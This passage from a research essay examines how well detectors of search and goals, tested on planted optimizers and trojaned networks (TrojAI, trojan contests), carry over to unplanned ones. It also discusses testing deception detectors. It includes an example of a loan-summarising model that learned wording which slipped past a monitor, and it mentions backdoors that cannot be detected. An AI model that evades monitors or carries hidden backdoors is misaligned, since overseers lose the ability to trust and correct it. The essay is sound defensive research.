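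The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes exemplars, which represent a whole group, from surrogates, which must respond to an intervention as the target would. A planted optimizer needs to be a surrogate, because probes and causal interventions should work on it as they would on an unplanned optimizer. Biologists can check a surrogate by comparing results in mice with results in people. Researchers can't yet make this comparison for inference networks, because nobody has confirmed an unplanned optimizer in one.

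Handwritten networks are more like the squid that physiologists used to study nerves. Physiologists chose the squid because its giant nerve fiber was easy to measure, not because it was a typical animal. Biologists call such species Krogh organisms and don't usually generalize from them as they do from mice. A handwritten best-first search is likewise useful because its list of candidates is in a known place.

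Biologists also have to balance control against realism. Inbred laboratory mice make experiments easier to repeat but can be less representative, so some researchers now expose them to microbes again. Adding ordinary data to a planted model's training is a similar compromise. Experimenters with networks have a large advantage because they can copy a network exactly and repeat its training with a single change.

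### What an easy test can prove

Unrealistic planted models can still be useful. Suppose developers claim that their detector finds any search that controls a network's output. If the detector misses a handwritten best-first search that controls the output, the claim is false, however strange the network is. Experimenters can therefore rule out bad detectors with little effort before anyone builds a realistic test.

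A detector's failure to find a planted search refutes its developers' claim only if the search is present and active, which experimenters can check by disabling it. The claim must also cover the network tested. If the developers claim only that the detector works on normally trained networks, they could blame a failure on the artificial weights. They would sometimes be right, since small gradients may have handicapped some methods on Gupta and colleagues' planted circuits, and the logit lens did worse on damaged models. A failure refutes this narrower claim only if the planted case is easier for the detector than the cases the claim covers.

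Success on an easy case proves much less. One detector might recognize search while another recognizes the trace of narrow fine-tuning. Both could flag all 50 planted networks and none of the 50 original networks. But the second detector would miss an optimizer that arose in ordinary training without that trace. Testing more networks planted the same way wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would all contain both the search and the trace.

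Experimenters could separate the two detectors with sham plants, named after the sham operations used as controls in surgical trials. A sham plant goes through the same fine-tuning as a real one, but on data that doesn't teach it the objective. For the random walk, experimenters could train the real plant on forecasts shifted by 1/4 toward the target g, and the sham on forecasts shifted by 1/4 in a random direction. With squared error as the loss, the random shifts should average out and leave the sham outputting about 1/2 everywhere.

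The experimenters would need to draw a new direction each time a position appears in the training data. If they kept one direction for each position, the sham would learn to push z right in some places and left in others, and z would tend to collect wherever a push to the right met a push to the left. The sham would then have accidental targets.

Suppose a detector flags 45 of 50 real plants, 2 of 50 original networks and 38 of 50 shams. Its sensitivity is 90 percent. Its false-alarm rate is 4 percent on the original networks but 76 percent on the shams, so the detector is mostly reacting to the fine-tuning.

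### Making plants more realistic

Experimenters can also try to remove the marks of planting, but each way of doing so makes them less certain of what they planted.

| Change | What becomes more realistic | What becomes less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in unrelated data | The training is less narrow | Whether the trait is as strong, and whether the added data left marks of its own |
| Use DPO instead of imitation | The model usually keeps more of its abilities | How the model arrives at the preferred answers |
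| Put the trait into the original training | There is no separate planting stage | Whether the other data diluted or changed the trait |
| Train a student on a planted model's outputs | The training text looks more like a model's ordinary output | Whether the student learned the mechanism or only its results |
| Average the planted weights with the original ones | The model recovers abilities and its usual style | Whether a mechanism with several steps survives |
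| Let ordinary training produce a search | Nobody plants anything | Whether the network searches at all |

Training a student is an especially risky way to plant an optimizer because, as with some of Kim and colleagues' transformers, good performance doesn't show that the student copied its teacher's method. A search detector might fail to flag a student because the student doesn't search. To find out, experimenters would have to disable the suspected search in each student instead of relying on what they know about the teacher.

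Averaging weights could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues recommend it as a way to repair a damaged organism, using

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights.

One of their models showed its planted bias about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below their threshold at 0.6 and lower. A search that runs through several layers may be more fragile than this kind of bias. If three successive layers each multiply a signal by a planted weight, and the original weights contribute nothing, q = 0.8 leaves 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the signal, compared with 80 percent for a habit that depends on a single layer. Real layers are more complicated, so this is only a rough guide, but a model could lose its planted search while keeping its planted habits.

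Putting the objective into a network's original training may be the most realistic way to plant it, but this is expensive and requires access to the original training data. For the random walk, suppose the experimenters shift 2.5 percent of the training forecasts by 1/4 toward g and leave the rest at 1/2. If nothing distinguishes the shifted examples, squared-error training would teach the network the average of all the forecasts, which is biased toward g by 0.025 × 0.25, or about 0.006. This bias is slightly below the detection limit of 0.007 calculated earlier for averaged forecasts, but it would hold z to an average distance of 40 steps from g in the long run.

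To plant the full bias of 1/4 with so few examples, the experimenters would have to give those examples something in common, such as a topic. The network could then learn to steer only when that topic comes up.

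## Does success on planted optimizers carry over to unplanned ones?

A network that steers only when one topic comes up contains a backdoor, also called a trojan. Researchers have planted trojans and tried to detect them on a much larger scale than they have planted optimizers. Their results show how a detector built on one set of planted defects can perform on another.

The longest record comes from TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrojAI's organizers produced 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans. These ranged from small networks that screen files for malware to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

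Each round of the program had its own task, such as recognizing traffic signs or answering questions about a text. Teams received labeled networks and used them to build a detector. They submitted it as a sealed program to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran it on networks the teams had never seen. Teams could resubmit about twice a day, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to these hidden networks. NIST kept a separate holdout set to check for this.

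Within a round, the best detectors did well. TrojAI's main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A team led by Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in the 12 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list its results. It used trigger inversion, which works backward from the network to find an input change that forces a particular answer. Indiana University's team used the same general approach in eight of those rounds and scored between 0.61 and 0.95. Both teams had practiced on networks from the same round they were tested on.

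### When the trojans changed

Reese and colleagues tested each detector from three successive rounds of image classification on networks from the other two rounds. One team's detectors for the middle round did well on that round but poorly on the first and last. Another team's detectors for the last round did well on it but poorly on both earlier rounds. A third team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its last-round entries also did well on the first round and reasonably well on the second. By the last round, all three teams had seen networks from the earlier rounds, so even the third team's success shows only that one detector can cover several familiar kinds of trojan.

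Changing the task altogether was harder. When the program moved from images to language, teams had to do a lot of new work even if they kept the same basic technique.

Within a task, many detectors coped with new architectures and training datasets but were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the length of training, the network's accuracy and the kind of trigger. Testing a detector of planted optimizers only on a new architecture could therefore make it look more dependable than it is.

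Some detectors could also exploit traces of planting. In one language-model round, the organizers used triggers such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". After training, a model given the first word would supply the other two, which made the trigger easy to find whether or not it set off anything harmful. Fine-tuning many networks from one original left another trace, because a detector could compare each network's weights with those of the original. The organizers trained networks from scratch where they could, partly to avoid making detection this easy.

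Detectors had mixed results on weaker trojans. For a question-answering round, Reese and colleagues collected networks whose trojans had worked too unreliably to qualify for the original test. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. They then repeated the experiment for a language-model round. Four detectors had perfect scores on that round's original test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker trojans, and the worst was close to guessing.

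### Flaws that nobody planted

TrojAI also had to deal with flaws that nobody had planted. For example, a classifier of aerial photographs could learn to associate soccer fields with schools, and may then label a military base as a school because it has a soccer field. An adversary could exploit this by building a soccer field on a base. Reese and colleagues call such a flaw a natural vulnerability. One of their goals was to find out whether a detector that is good at finding planted trojans is also good at finding natural vulnerabilities, which is close to the question of this section. They developed a way to measure these vulnerabilities but left the comparison with detectors to later work.

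They compared the strength of planted and natural flaws in networks that recognize traffic signs. For each network, they searched for small patches that would make it misread a sign. Some patches found for trojaned networks reproduced a planted trigger. Excluding those, clean and trojaned networks were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80 percent of the time. The organizers had built the planted triggers to work almost always, so a detector that relies on triggers being that reliable could miss natural flaws.

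False alarms were also uneven across clean networks. In most of the rounds examined, between 4 and 14 percent of clean networks drew false alarms from at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds, these networks had received more training against misleading inputs than other clean networks. In one round, half of them had been trained on a single dataset of grocery reviews. A detector's false alarm rate can therefore also change when it is used on networks that were trained differently.

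### Trojans that people had to recognize

In TrojAI, a program classified each network as trojaned or clean. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, instead tested whether interpretability tools could help people find trojans. They planted 12 in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training data. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley face, four by a visual style, such as jaguar fur, and four by an ordinary object in the scene. For example, the network learned to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

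Tools that highlight the important parts of an image did badly. Even when they received images containing the trigger, most struggled to beat a simple program that marks edges. Tools that generate images from scratch did better. In the best case, crowdworkers who looked at a tool's images identified the right trigger 49 percent of the time from a list of eight. Guessing would give 12.5 percent. If people who didn't recognize the trigger guessed at random, they recognized it about 42 percent of the time, since

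0.42 + 0.58 × 1/8 ≈ 0.49.

The task was also easier than a real search for unknown flaws. The researchers knew which wrong answer each trojan produced and aimed the tools at that answer.

A later contest used the same network and four more trojans, whose triggers the organizers kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries identified all four triggers, while another identified only one, a spoon. A new method beat the 49 percent record, although trojans triggered by a style remained hard to find.

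This is better evidence than rediscovering known triggers, but all four secret trojans responded to ordinary objects, as did four of the published ones, so the contest tested new triggers without testing a new type of trojan. Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which testers of a newly trained inference network may not have. Casper and colleagues describe such benchmarks as "a basic sanity check" and acknowledge that real bugs may not resemble trojans.

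### Leaving out a whole recipe

A stricter test of transfer would withhold one method of planting optimizers from the people who develop the detector. Suppose experimenters have five methods of planting a search: writing the weights by hand, training a network to follow a compiled program, building a search loop into the architecture, training on graph problems, and training a student to imitate a teacher that searches. They develop the detector and set its threshold using four of these methods, then test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each method has been held out once.

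The unfamiliar recipe has to produce sham plants as well as real ones, or a detector that flags anything unusual would get a perfect score. The experimenters should also report the result for each recipe separately. A detector that catches 95 percent of the optimizers from four recipes and 10 percent from the fifth still averages 78 percent, and nobody knows which recipe an unplanned optimizer would most resemble.

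Building more networks with each recipe makes the five figures more precise but doesn't add any recipes. If the detector works on all five, the earlier formula for perfect scores gives a 95 percent lower bound of only 55 percent on the share of recipes it can handle. That bound also assumes that the five are a random sample of the ways an optimizer can arise, when they come only from the ways researchers have thought of to make one.

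After all five tests, the developers have seen every recipe and may adjust the detector to fix its failures. It would help if somebody else designed a sixth recipe and kept it secret until the developers had finished.

Experimenters can leave out an architecture in much the same way, for example by developing a detector on transformers and testing it on recurrent networks. Many detectors won't run on a new architecture without changes. If the developers retrain a probe on planted optimizers in the new architecture, a good result shows that their method works there, but not that the original probe does. That may be enough for an inference network, since experimenters can plant optimizers in that architecture too.

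| What the developers don't see | What a fall in sensitivity would suggest |
|---|---|
| Some of the networks from each recipe | The detector fits individual networks too closely |
| Every network from one recipe | It relies on traces of particular recipes |
| Every network with one architecture | It relies on where a familiar architecture stores things |
| Every network that learned to plan without planting | Planted searches differ from learned ones in a way that matters |

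The last test comes closest to showing whether detectors work on unplanned optimizers. Experimenters could collect networks that learned to plan by themselves, like the Sokoban and chess networks, and mix them with networks for the same games that don't plan, such as versions saved early in training. The people running the detector would not know which were which.

Those two networks are well known, so developers may have designed their detectors with them in mind. A fair test would need new networks, preferably trained on unfamiliar games. It would also need many kinds of game, because several copies of the Sokoban network with the same algorithm are hardly independent cases. Even then, success would be weak evidence that a detector could find an optimizer in a network trained only to estimate probabilities, because the reward in such games clearly favors planning.

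### The optimizers that nobody finds

Unlike with planted optimizers, researchers know about an unplanned one only if they look inside the network and find it. If their methods miss one, its network is either left out of the test or labeled "clean".

Suppose a large collection of networks contains 100 unplanned optimizers. Researchers inspect the collection and find the 60 whose plans are easy to read, but miss the other 40, which spread their search across many parts of the network. They then test two detectors on the whole collection.

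| | Flags among the 60 known optimizers | Flags among the 40 unknown ones | Measured sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 54 | 4 | 90% | 58% |
| **Detector B** | 54 | 30 | 90% | 84% |

Detector B is much better, but the test would rank it lower. The two detectors appear equally sensitive, and the test counts the 30 unknown optimizers that B finds as false alarms. Developers who tried to improve B's score would be training it to ignore those optimizers.

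Using two methods of inspection helps a little, because the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many optimizers both missed. Suppose probes find 60 optimizers, reading the weights finds 50, and 40 are found by both. The probes found 40 of the 50 that reading the weights found, or 80 percent. If the methods succeed independently, the probes also found about 80 percent of all the optimizers, which puts the total at about 75. The two methods together found 70, so about five remain undiscovered.

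Biologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if some animals are easier to catch both times. Estimates of the number of optimizers made this way are probably too low for the same reason, because a plan stored in one place is easier to find both with a probe and in the weights.

### Labels that don't come from looking inside

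Testers could avoid some of this circularity by labeling a network according to what it can do, such as whether its answers improve with more thinking time. A network that searches can often use extra steps to find a better answer, as the Sokoban network does, and testers can measure this improvement without knowing how the network stores its plans.

The label can also be wrong. The test would miss a search like the chess network's, because a network that answers in a single pass has no extra time to use. It would also wrongly pick out networks that only do inference, such as one that needs several rounds of belief propagation to settle on a probability.

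Even a perfect detector would look imperfect against such a label. Suppose 40 of 100 networks search, and the extra-time test labels 32 of them as searchers, along with 6 of the other 60. A detector that flags exactly the 40 searchers would flag 32 of the 38 networks with positive labels, for an apparent sensitivity of 84 percent. It would also flag 8 of the 62 with negative labels, for an apparent specificity of 87 percent. Testers can correct for this if they know the label's error rates. They could estimate those rates on handwritten networks, though the rates might not carry over either.

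Combining labels is safer than relying on one. Testers could look for networks that improve with extra time and also solve unfamiliar problems requiring a longer search than any in training. They would have to exclude detectors that use the same evidence as the labels, because a detector that measures improvement with extra time would naturally agree with a label based on that improvement.

### The same trouble with deception

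People who build lie detectors for language models face a similar problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labeled examples they need to test these detectors. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants.

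Behavior often doesn't show whether a system is optimizing for something or acting from habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, then run into the garden to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest checking how the dog behaves when the owner is clearly skeptical. This resembles the tests that change the consequences of an answer to distinguish an optimizer from a habit.

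Labels can be wrong even when they seem obvious. In an early version of one test, the prompt told a model that the user would succeed in making a biological weapon if the model answered a question correctly. The test's designers counted a wrong answer as deception. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This openness suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

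Researchers can also label a model deceptive when it writes down an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this works fairly well for current models, but it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down the intention. A detector that only recognized written intentions to deceive could therefore get a perfect score. Tests on unplanned optimizers have the same circularity, because the method of finding positive cases determines which kinds of case the test contains.

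Researchers can't be sure a model is deceptive just because they trained it to be. They can fine-tune it on documents that state a false fact, but they still have to check whether it believes the fact. If they also train it to conceal the belief, they remove much of the behavior they would use to check. Apparent deception in ordinary use has even more possible explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically there at all.

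Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple deception also work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. Detectors of planted optimizers are easier to test, because someone who writes a network's weights by hand knows whether it contains a search. Writing weights by hand doesn't provide the same certainty about a language model's beliefs. Testing detectors on unplanned optimizers, though, poses much the same problem as testing them on strategic deception.

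### Why detection might carry over

The best reason to expect transfer is that all searches share some computation. To choose a move because of where it leads, a network must first compute something about where it leads, and that information has to exist somewhere between the input and the output. The Sokoban and chess networks differ in size, architecture and training, yet researchers could read future moves from the activations of both.

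These shared demands don't determine how a network stores the information. A probe trained to read a list of candidates might find nothing in the path-merging transformers, for example. A causal test should depend less on the format. Testers can change the value of a possible outcome and check if the network's choice changes to match, whether the network compares a list of options or extends several routes at once. They still have to find where the network represents that value, unless they can change it through the input.

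One encouraging case from TrojAI is BAIT, a detector designed to reconstruct the response that an attacker planted in a language model. Its developers built it for one version of a round, and it got a perfect score on the revised version on its first attempt, without tuning. However, the final test set for that round contained only 12 models. Both versions also involved the same general kind of defect, a trigger phrase that produces a planted response, and an unplanned optimizer might have no trigger phrase.

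### Why it might not

A detector can generalize only if the new cases and the old ones share a feature it can detect, and they may not. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent may use this pattern to predict the program's moves. But the program may have no representation of a discovered attack, because its search can find each one separately.

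They consider this exact mechanism unlikely in language models. Still, it shows that a regular pattern of behavior needn't have a single internal cause. A network might often favor answers that lead to a particular outcome without storing that outcome as a target. A goal detector developed on networks where experimenters put the target in a known place could then fail, because nothing in ordinary training requires information about a goal to be stored in one place.

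Pressure to look harmless could make the problem worse. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded it for favoring applicants of some nationalities, while a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have learned this as a reflex, without planning to deceive anyone.

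The same could happen with optimizers if developers use a detector's result during training, or repeatedly discard flagged networks and train replacements. Suppose 10 networks contain optimizers, and the detector catches 95 percent of the 6 easy cases and 10 percent of the 4 hard ones. On average it catches 6.1 of the 10. If developers discard those, about 3.9 remain, 3.6 of them hard. Another detector with the same strengths and weaknesses would then catch only about 17 percent of them. Sensitivity measured on planted optimizers before any such filtering would no longer apply afterward.

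There are also theoretical results showing that an attacker can use cryptography to plant some behaviors that no efficient test can find.

Detectors of search probably have a better chance of carrying over to unplanned optimizers than detectors of goals, because a search has to compute something about its options, whereas a goal need not be represented separately in the network. No experiment has yet measured how much sensitivity either kind of detector would lose in the transfer.

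### What a loss of sensitivity does to a clean result

In the earlier example of 1,000 networks, where one in ten contained an optimizer and the detector had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the detector left 720 clean networks and 10 optimizers unflagged. An unflagged network therefore contains an optimizer with probability

10 / (10 + 720) ≈ 1.4%.

This is a large improvement on the original 10 percent. But suppose experimenters measured the 0.9 on planted optimizers and the detector catches only 40 percent of unplanned ones. It then misses 60, and the probability falls only to

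60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7%.

A detector's success rate could plausibly fall from 0.9 on planted optimizers to 0.4 on unplanned ones, since the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench fell by about as much when the training method changed.

| Sensitivity to unplanned optimizers | Optimizers missed, out of 100 | Chance that an unflagged network contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 0.65 | 35 | 4.6% |
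| 0.4 | 60 | 7.7% |
| 0.2 | 80 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 11.1% |

If sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.4 seem equally likely, their average, 0.65, gives a 4.6 percent probability that a network with a clean result contains an optimizer. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the detector flags networks with optimizers as often as networks without them, so a clean result doesn't change the probability of an optimizer. Below 0.2, a clean result makes an optimizer slightly more likely. This could happen if training removed whatever the detector responds to from networks with optimizers but not from the others.

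The same calculation works with odds. A clean result multiplies the odds that a network contains an optimizer by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

With a specificity of 0.8, this factor is 1/8 when the sensitivity is 0.9 and 3/4 when it is 0.4. Raising the specificity to 0.98 would greatly reduce false alarms but would lower the 7.7 percent figure only to 6.4 percent.

Running more detectors could make up for the lost sensitivity, but it would take clean results from about seven independent detectors with a sensitivity of 0.4 to match one clean result from a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9, since (3/4)⁷ is about 1/7.5. If the seven detectors' developers had all practiced on the same planted optimizers, the detectors would probably miss many of the same unplanned ones, and the later clean results would add much less evidence.
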